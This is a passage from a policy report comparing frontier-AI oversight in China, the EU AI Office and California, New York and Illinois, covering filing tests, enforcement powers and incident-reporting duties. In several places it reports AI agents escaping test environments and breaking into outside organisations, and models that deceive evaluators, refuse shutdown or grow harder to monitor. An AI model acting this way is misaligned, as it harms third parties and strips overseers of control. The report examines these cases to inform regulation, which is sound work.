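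| Check | Smallest bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of all 31 risks, judged by people | 2,000 questions | 1,000 | At least 90% |
| The same, judged by software | The same bank | 1,000 | At least 90% |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 500 questions | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |
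| Training data, judged by people | n/a | 4,000 items of each type | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, judged by software | n/a | 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |

A model can pass with up to 100 bad answers in 1,000. It must also refuse at least 285 of 300 forbidden questions and no more than 15 of 300 permitted ones. The limit on refusals stops developers from making a model safe by having it refuse everything. The permitted questions must include some on China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a chatbot has to give acceptable answers to some political questions and cannot always change the subject.

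A model can pass while failing completely on one risk, because the pass marks are averages. The standard requires at least 50 questions on the promotion of terrorism. In a bank of 2,000, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them. A model that answered all 25 badly and everything else well would score 97.5%. The refusal test might miss the failure too. Its minimum of 20 questions in a bank of 500 comes to about 12 in a sample of 300, and a model that answered those 12 and refused the rest would score 96%. In practice, an official who saw such answers would probably stop the filing. A 90% pass mark makes sense for offensive or inaccurate content, where one bad answer does limited harm, but not for instructions on building a biological weapon, where one accurate answer could do far more.

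### How a voluntary standard becomes compulsory

The "T" in the standard's number marks it as a recommendation, but its introduction gives "filing and registration management" as one of its purposes. The Interim Measures require a safety assessment without describing one, while the standard describes one in detail. Few developers have a reason to use another method, since they would have to persuade officials that it was just as good.

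The standard came from Technical Committee 260 (TC260), the national cybersecurity standards committee, which works under the CAC. TC260 published a first version as a technical document in February 2024, consulted on a draft national standard that May, and finalized it a year later. The drafters included DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Including developers gave TC260 people who knew what was feasible, but it also let companies help set the requirements they would have to meet. CSET's translators doubt how far regulators can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese developers are competing hard and releasing models quickly.

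TC260 addresses longer-term risks in its AI Safety Governance Framework, a catalogue of risks and countermeasures that it has revised every September since 2024. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes version 2.0 as non-binding but a possible preview of technical standards and regulations. That version covered the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Prothom Alo's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, it also included the risk of a sudden "leap" in intelligence, after which an AI system might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power.

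TC260 released version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026 under the CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). 高, in the Korean outlet OhmyNews, describes a new five-level grading of risks and separate treatment of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and robots. Under the framework, each agent gets an identity and only the permissions it needs, and a person approves high-risk operations. The framework also analyses cases of models that deceived evaluators or refused to shut down. It counts supply-chain disruption from other countries' export controls as an AI safety risk, so its definition of safety also serves Chinese foreign policy.

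China is moving from voluntary guidance to mandatory rules faster for AI agents than it did for chatbots. In May the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued guidelines on agents. The guidelines call for mandatory standards, filing and product recalls in high-risk sectors such as healthcare and public safety, according to City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations*. In July the national standards authority approved work on a mandatory standard for public-facing agents. The standard will provide a legal basis for supervision, market access and testing, according to 宜 (2026) in *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项*. China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company, is among the lead drafters. Once the standard is in force, providers will have to comply whether or not an official asks them to during filing.

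### Labels, companions and the Cybersecurity Law

Since 1 September 2025, Chinese rules have required two labels on AI-generated content. One is visible, such as a watermark saying that AI made the picture. The other is in the file's metadata, where software can read it. The labels help readers recognise fakes and help the authorities trace their origin, but they do not limit what a model can do.

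The legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, and the changes took effect in January 2026. They include the law's first article on AI, which commits the state to supporting the technology and improving ethics rules, risk monitoring and assessment. The article mostly sets duties for the government and does not require developers to conduct testing, but it gives the CAC and other ministries a stronger statutory basis for future rules.

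In April, the CAC and four other departments announced rules on human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots. The rules took effect in July. Providers are responsible for safety from deployment through upgrades to shutdown, and may not give users' conversations to third parties, according to GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026). They are also subject to security assessments and algorithm filing, according to Xinhua's *China accelerates AI agent governance amid emerging security risks*. Shanghai's cyberspace office had already summoned the operator of Zhumengdao in June 2025, after virtual characters on the role-play app produced vulgar content.

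### What filing leaves out

A developer can train a very capable model and use it internally, for instance to write code or run experiments, without filing it. The Interim Measures exempt such use, and GB/T 45654 likewise defines a generative AI service as one offered to the public. Other laws on data and network security still apply, but none requires testing the model for dangerous capabilities.

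MIIT's ethics reviews come closest to filling this gap, because they cover research as well as products. A draft from August 2025 required a second review by experts for certain projects, including research on highly autonomous decision systems, and MIIT and other authorities have since issued guidance on ethics reviews. The reviews usually begin with a committee inside the developer's organisation, which may ask good questions about a risky project but is accountable to the people who want it to go ahead.

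Open-weight release is another gap. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the trained parameters that let anyone run and modify a model. Publishing weights for download is not obviously a "service to the public", so in practice filing applies to whoever uses the model to run a chatbot in China. Someone who downloads the weights can also remove the refusals that helped the model pass the tests. The Ministry of Commerce, rather than the CAC, has moved to regulate the release of weights. On 16 October it proposed export licences for the weights and core technology of the most advanced models, and it required developers to register such exports in the meantime, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). A week later, state media said DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open-source releases and overseas licensing, according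 to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*.

Neither hacking nor biological capability appears by name among the 31 risks in GB/T 45654. An answer that helped a terrorist would presumably fail under terrorism or national security, but that tests how the model answers ordinary questions. The standard does not require a capability test, which would give the model tools, a realistic target and many attempts, preferably with its refusals switched off.

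Wang Lihong, a deputy bureau head at the CAC, warned on 1 September about frontier models that find software vulnerabilities and break out of test environments, according to Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack*. She also said AI had lowered barriers in biology and genetics, but presented this as a matter of research ethics rather than weapons.

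Chinese developers have started to act on cyber risk although no filing rule requires it. Ding and Anderson reported in November, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had released models with weaker offensive cyber skills since the Commerce Ministry proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. The timing suggests that the proposal had some effect, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because Z.ai carried out security reviews before releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, two months before the proposal.

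### Censorship, or a licence that could grow

Many observers see filing mainly as censorship. The blocked-keyword library must have at least 200 entries for each "socialist core values" risk, but only 100 for each kind of discrimination. In its notes on the 2024 predecessor, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, CSET says that some of the risks are familiar internationally, but that the guidance on questions about Chinese politics and history is specific to a "tightly censored" internet. According to 24.KG's *Китай ужесточил регулирование искусственного интеллекта*, the Wall Street Journal also described the requirements as a way to stop chatbots from undermining the state, but said officials were trying not to burden the industry too heavily.

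The filing system's machinery supports a more hopeful reading than its test questions do. China already has a checkpoint before public release, provincial staff who deal with developers every week, a committee (TC260) that can write tests, and the power to take a service offline. Brian Tse, who heads the AI safety research group Concordia AI, said in Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ in how they frame and rank them. If so, TC260 could add a cyber or biological test to the standard, and the CAC could expect the results with every application, without waiting for the legislature.

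Filing today is better described as censorship than as a check on dangerous capabilities, because officials mostly test content and pay the most attention to the political categories. Filing could plausibly serve as a capability check for public chatbots and agents, where the CAC has the legal power but mostly lacks suitable tests. It would also need different testers, since people who can judge an answer about Tiananmen Square may not know how to tell whether a model can hack into a power station. For models that stay inside a company, the CAC would also need the legal right to demand tests, which would require a change to the Interim Measures or a new statute. The NDRC said in July that it would speed up work on an AI law.

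## The EU AI Office and its powers over model developers

Developers can release general-purpose AI models in the European Union without prior official approval, but doing so brings legal duties. The AI Office checks whether developers meet them.

### A regulator inside the Commission

The European Commission set up the AI Office in 2024 within DG CONNECT, its digital department. The office is not a separate legal entity. The AI Act gives the powers over general-purpose models to the Commission, which exercises them through the office, so the Commission, not the office's director, would decide to fine a developer. The encyclopaedia article *European Artificial Intelligence Office* names the director as Lucilla Sioli, an economist who has been an EU official since 1997.

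The office has six units, two advisers and more than 125 staff, according to the European Commission. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in a parliamentary reply that it had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most of that unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Many of the other staff work on promoting AI, so the number who supervise developers is smaller than the total.

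The AI Office took a long time to fill senior technical posts. Its AI safety unit had no head until December 2025, when the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, who has two decades of experience in digital policy (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). The office found a lead scientific adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, only in 2026, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The safety unit did attract good researchers early on, including Jan Brauner from Oxford and RAND and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK AI Security Institute, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The same article counted well over 100 responsibilities for the office as a whole.

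### One developer's path through the Act

Suppose an American company plans to train the 400-billion-parameter model from the first section's example, using more compute than the AI Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the computing threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. Developers budget their computing before a large training run, so the notice may fall due months before the model is finished. The company files the notice through EU SEND, a secure platform the Commission uses for documents from model providers. It can argue at the same time that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, despite the amount of computing used to train it. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the systemic-risk class.

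A model above the threshold enters the class without a formal designation. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. A company can ask for a reassessment six months after designation if it has new reasons.

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider from outside the EU also needs an authorised representative inside it. Systemic risk brings four further duties:

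- evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave)
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office
- protect the model and its hardware from attack

Systemic risks include biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, offensive hacking and harmful manipulation, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A developer that publishes a model's weights under an open licence can be exempt from some of the documentation requirements, but not if the model poses systemic risk.

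These duties began on 2 August 2025, but models that were on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### The Code of Practice

The Act states most of these duties in general terms. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025, supplies the detail in three chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, and companies can show compliance by following the Code. Those that don't sign have the same legal duties and must show compliance another way. The Commission has warned that they may receive more requests for information.

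The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. CSET called it the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. Signatories state in advance how much risk they will accept, and give the AI Office a report on each new model around the time of release. They also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. The deadline for first reporting a serious incident depends on the harm. It is two days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days for some other harms.

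OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the whole Code. Meta refused in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and objected to the copyright rules. The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included none of the large Chinese developers.

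Refusing to sign the Code could matter most for outside testing. Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists in November that the AI Act obliges developers of very capable models to use external experts, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Act's articles require state-of-the-art evaluation and adversarial testing, but only the Code requires external testers. This distinction hardly affects OpenAI and Anthropic, which have signed the Code. To require outside testing from Meta, which has not signed, the Commission would have to argue that internal testing alone falls short of the state of the art. That argument is reasonable, but no court has yet ruled on it.

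### From a letter to a withdrawal

Under Article 91, the AI Office can ask a provider for its documentation and anything else it needs to check compliance. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that a request must include its legal basis and purpose, the information required, a deadline and a warning of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Before sending one, the office may hold informal talks with the provider, which the Act calls a structured dialogue.

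Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model only if the developer's answers to its requests are not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can test the model itself or appoint independent experts, but must first consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board. The Commission can require access through an API, the interface that lets other software use a model, or by deeper technical means, including source code. The Act does not set up routine testing before release, though some press accounts, including Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, say that the Commission can evaluate models at that stage.

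Under Article 93, the Commission can tell a provider to comply with its duties. If an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can also require the provider to reduce that risk. It can restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The provider can offer commitments instead, which the Commission can make binding and then close the matter. Withdrawal would work for a model that customers reach through the developer's servers, but it would do little about open weights that thousands of people had already downloaded.

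**Article 101: fines.** The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks its duties, fails to answer a request, refuses access for an evaluation or ignores a corrective measure. The ceiling depends on the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year:

maximum fine = €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher

The maximum fine is 3% of a company's turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion can be fined up to €600 million. A company with a turnover of €200 million can be fined up to €15 million, which is 7.5% of its turnover. When setting the amount, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach. It must also send the company its preliminary findings and hear its defence. The EU's Court of Justice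 can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

A large developer may fear having its model withdrawn from the market more than a fine. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) reports that Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects corrective orders to outnumber major fines in the first year. He argues that an order to stop using a system until it complies could do more damage than a single penalty. Such an order would also hurt European companies that had built products on the model, which gives the Commission a reason to prefer negotiated fixes.

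### The scientific panel's alerts

The European Commission appointed 60 independent experts to the AI Act's scientific panel in June 2026, according to its announcement, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They serve for two years in a personal capacity, and no country may have more than three nationals on the panel. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs it. Its members include Yoshua Bengio, whom the Commission describes as one of the pioneers of modern AI, and Abate, the AI Office's lead scientific adviser.

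Under Article 90, the panel can send the office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that an unclassified model meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. The panel must give its reasons and describe the facts. After informing the Board, the Commission can use its powers, including evaluating the model. An alert would make inaction harder to defend, because the Commission would be ignoring a written warning from experts it had chosen.

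So far the panel has mostly helped the office ask better questions. It met Virkkunen on 9 October to discuss models escaping their developers' control, and then contributed questions to the office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. On 23 November members met in Brussels to plan work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control and weapons of mass destruction. The Commission's account of that meeting mentions no formal alert.

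### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Two days later, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them.

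About ten developers of the most advanced models received letters with questions on safety, and about 20 companies received letters on copyright and training data, Virkkunen said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko*. She confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients. The safety letters asked how developers secure their models, use outside evaluators and monitor models after release, and came with guidance on running an external evaluation. The copyright letters went to companies that had published no training-data summary and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office, according to Mondaq. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported that some providers received no letter because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

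It is not entirely clear how far the first letters bound their recipients. Mondaq treats requests to model providers as legally binding, and Article 101 provides for a fine for failing to answer. Yet the letters were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. In EU competition law, a company may decline a simple request without penalty, and only a formal decision compels an answer. Every company replied, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*, so nobody has had to settle the question under the AI Act.

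By October the office was concentrating on break-ins by AI systems. OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic had disclosed that its models gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies had voluntarily given the office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the Commission as investigating both companies.

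On 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic another set of questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them, whether they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

Virkkunen said the second round was needed because the Commission still lacked a full picture after companies had filed incident reports, and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, ECO reported. This limits the usefulness of a duty to report incidents, since developers cannot report those they have not noticed.

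Employees and contractors can also use a whistleblower tool to report problems to the office and answer its follow-up questions anonymously. Companies that build on someone else's model can complain under Article 89(2) if they suspect a breach. Members of the public have a complaints tool, but it does not cover the duties of general-purpose model providers, according to Help Net Security. The whistleblower tool is probably the most promising of these for safety, since only insiders are likely to know about a failed test or an escape that the company kept quiet.

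By early December the Commission had not announced any fines or corrective measures against model developers. Virkkunen said that requests for information always come first and that investigations could follow.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The AI part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws, took effect in July 2026. It left the duties of general-purpose model providers in place and did not delay the AI Office's powers to enforce them. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

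The Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising AI systems built by the same company or corporate group as the underlying model, and AI systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines. The office therefore supervises both OpenAI's models and ChatGPT. If a different company builds a hospital assistant on an OpenAI model, a national authority supervises the assistant and the AI Office supervises the model.

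The office can inspect a provider's premises and interview people there when investigating the AI systems it supervises, according to Mondaq. The articles on models do not give it these powers. An inspector could therefore enter a developer's European office to examine its chatbot, but would have to rely on documents and technical access to examine the underlying model. As proposed, the package also called for the office to run an EU-wide regulatory sandbox from 2028, where companies could test AI products under supervision, according to the Council of the EU.

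A ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material began to apply on 2 December 2026. The AI Office and national authorities share enforcement, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Both limits are more than double those for a developer that neglects a systemic risk.

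### Models in testing and models kept inside

The break-ins of summer 2026 happened during testing, and Article 2 of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, say this leaves Europeans "unprotected". Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier rejects that, saying the law applies from the testing phase if a provider suffers a loss of control that affects the EU's internal market, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. After Google disclosed a similar incident, Soares (2026) reported in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that legal experts have also questioned how far the powers extend.

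The Commission could make two arguments. First, the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that breaks into a real company is plainly operating outside the laboratory. However, the drafters were thinking of planned trials rather than accidents. Second, Commission guidance treats different stages of a model's development as the same model. If a developer is retraining or testing a model that Europeans can already use, the duties attached to it arguably continue. The second argument is better, but it would be weaker for an entirely new model that no customer had used.

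Models that a company uses only internally are even harder for the AI Office to regulate. Under the Act's recitals (explanatory text that helps courts interpret it), a model does not count as on the market if its use is purely internal, is not needed to provide a service to others, and does not affect the rights of people in the EU. A laboratory in San Francisco could use its strongest model for months to write code or train a successor without clearly triggering the Act's duties.

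Anthropic's cyber models raised a related problem because the company did not at first offer them in Europe. According to RTÉ's *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says*, Regnier argued that Anthropic had committed to the Code of Practice, which obliges signatories to address risks from their services whether or not they offer them in Europe. That argument may have worked with Anthropic, but the Code is voluntary and would not bind a company that had refused to sign it.

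### A large market and a small safety unit

The AI Office has influence mainly because few developers want to abandon the EU market of about 450 million people. Every company that received the August letters answered them, although most are based outside the EU. The office can also use the threat of an evaluation or withdrawal to get changes before it makes a formal decision.

The safety unit has just over 40 staff, or about four for each developer that received the safety letter, and they have other work to do. Benifei doubts that the office has enough staff for the risks it faces. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, has said that enforcement is "not on the level" he would like (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

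The office also depends heavily on what companies choose to tell it. It can confirm that a safety report is complete, but without its own checks it will struggle to tell whether the report is true. Uuk reported that in November, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell asked EU leaders to pay for independent checks on developers' claims about computing use and test results. They also urged the Commission to follow its letters with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and model withdrawals.

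Foreign governments can restrict the office's access to models. OpenAI voluntarily gave the Commission access to a new model, but the Commission could not access Anthropic's Mythos for some time, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. The New Indian Express reported that the EU had to wait months to test Mythos after the US export-control orders, and that an EU official admitted this could happen again. Article 92 lets the Commission demand access, but a company could then have to choose between a European fine and an American penalty.

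The Trump administration has criticised EU investigations of American technology companies under digital laws other than the AI Act. It also declined to support a French plan for a G7 group that would test advanced models and share information about incidents, according to UA.News' *US did not support France's initiative on advanced AI safety* (2026). The Commission makes the final decision on fines and model withdrawals, so commissioners can weigh the risk of a trade dispute after the technical staff finish their work. No public evidence shows that they have softened an AI Act case for this reason, but they have not yet had to decide a major one.

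## American state agencies with frontier AI laws

In the United States, only three states have laws that impose binding duties written specifically for frontier developers. California's has been in force since January 2026, New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's starts in stages in 2027 and 2028. Federal agencies can use general laws to restrict a model's export or sue a company that deceives its customers. The June 2026 order and the White House accord are voluntary. Congress had not changed these arrangements by early December. Lau and colleagues reported on 1 December that Representative Lori Trahan was still reworking the FRONTIER Act.

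States can regulate AI without permission from Congress under their general power to protect residents' health and safety, unless a federal law or the Constitution prevents it. Their laws also apply to companies based elsewhere. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) says that any developer whose models are accessible to users in California, New York or Illinois has to comply. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that lawmakers estimate the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market.

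### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The 400-billion-parameter model from the first section used 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, so the law would cover it only if its developer used more than another 6.4 × 10²⁵ to train it further.

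Most of the duties apply to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A laboratory that had raised billions of dollars from investors but had no products yet would not be subject to them.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a frontier AI framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

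The framework must cover ten subjects, including the company's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its use of outside testers and its protection of unreleased weights. With each new model, the company also publishes a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details but must keep the unredacted version for five years.

The company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, and the law then requires it to follow them. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), explains that companies have most of the technical knowledge and governments do not yet know which rules would work, so the state lets companies design their safeguards, collects evidence and checks their claims. The weakness is that a vague framework is hard to violate. The report lists the required level of detail among the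 choices California still has to make.

Large developers must also send California's disaster agency, the Office of Emergency Services, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. This may be the most valuable requirement in SB 53, because China's filing rules exempt models that stay inside a company and the EU's AI Act barely covers them. But the companies write the summaries themselves, and the law gives the office no right to test the models.

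Every frontier developer, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. There are four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it

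If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

Only California's Attorney General can enforce these duties, by suing for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller developer that hides an incident breaks the law without risking this fine. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. The law also protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents if they report a danger to the Attorney General or a federal authority.

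The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents exposed a gap in these definitions. The state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Three of the four categories require physical injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth, on deception, is somewhat open to interpretation, but it requires materially increased catastrophic risk. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it in 2024.

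OpenAI also wants the gap closed. In August it asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This requirement would cover an incident like the Hugging Face attack even if no one was hurt.

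### California's rules for auditors

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on who may audit AI companies. Under one of them, AB 1405, nobody may sell or conduct an audit of an AI system's compliance with state law from 1 January 2029 without registering with the Government Operations Agency. Auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work, and a firm may not assign anyone to an audit who, in the past 12 months, was materially responsible at the client for the subject of the audit. Auditors must keep their reports for at least ten years.

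SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier of state-credentialed "independent verification organizations". Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor, though an audit can help reduce its liability if its AI causes harm, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) explains. In an order nine days later, Newsom moved some of the deadlines forward by about a year and raised the idea of placing these organizations' staff inside frontier companies.

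### New York's registration office

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same thresholds and the same definition of a critical safety incident as California's SB 53. Lawmakers brought it closer to the California law in a final version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The two laws differ most in which office administers them.

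The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) is part of New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. Under the state's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the office's costs. The statement lists the company's main owners and people the office can contact, and the developer must file a new one at least every two years. DIGIT does not approve models, so registration is not a licence.

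After a hearing, DIGIT can charge a company $1,000 for each day it fails to register, or $365,000 for a full year. A frontier developer could easily afford that, but DIGIT also publishes a list of registered developers, and customers would notice if a company was missing from it.

New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The act requires a company's framework to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, a phrase that SB 53 doesn't use. Developers need DIGIT's agreement to depart from quarterly reports on internal use, and DIGIT can also write rules that add reporting duties. Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services can write rules only to accept a federal reporting system in place of the state's own.

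DIGIT is still small. Its first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, became deputy director for the RAISE Act in September, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. Attorney General Letitia James announced a special enforcement unit on 17 November. Her office was still recruiting lawyers for it, according to Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026). The RAISE Act lacks whistleblower protections like California's, but James's office has encouraged AI workers to come forward.

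New York also has its own testing centre, the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, which Hochul launched in November at Binghamton, a public university. The centre began with $25 million from the state and a $30 million gift from donors led by the businessman Tom Secunda, according to the Office of Governor Hochul's *Governor Hochul Launches the Nation’s First Independent AI Research Center* (2026). More than 80 scientists will contribute, using computers from Empire AI, a $500 million public-private partnership.

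The centre will help DIGIT review developers' safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). This help could matter a good deal, because a financial regulator is unlikely to know whether a company's test for biological risk is any good. But Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* notes that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly. The RAISE Act does not require developers to provide unreleased models, so the centre would need a company's consent to test one.

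### Illinois's yearly audits

Illinois went further by requiring outside audits. Under SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 to check whether they comply with their own safety frameworks. The full report goes to the Attorney General and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the developer publishes a redacted summary, according to National Law Review's *Client Alert- Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026).

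An earlier version of New York's law also included an annual audit, but the final text does not. In Illinois, the trade group TechNet objected that the state would be asking private firms to make "highly subjective determinations", WTOP News reported. The objection is partly valid, because an auditor can establish whether a company ran the tests it promised, but no settled standard exists for deciding whether those tests were good enough. But OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, and it passed the Illinois House unanimously.

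The table compares the three laws.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Disclosure statements and ban on false statements in 2027; most other duties in 2028 |
| Threshold | Over 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply above $500 million in revenue | Same | Same |
| Main duties | Framework, model reports, incident reports | Same, plus registration | Same, plus disclosure statements and yearly audits |
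| Receiving office | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General |
| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at risk |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation; $1,000 a day for not registering | Civil penalties, which only the Attorney General can pursue |

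### One incident on two clocks

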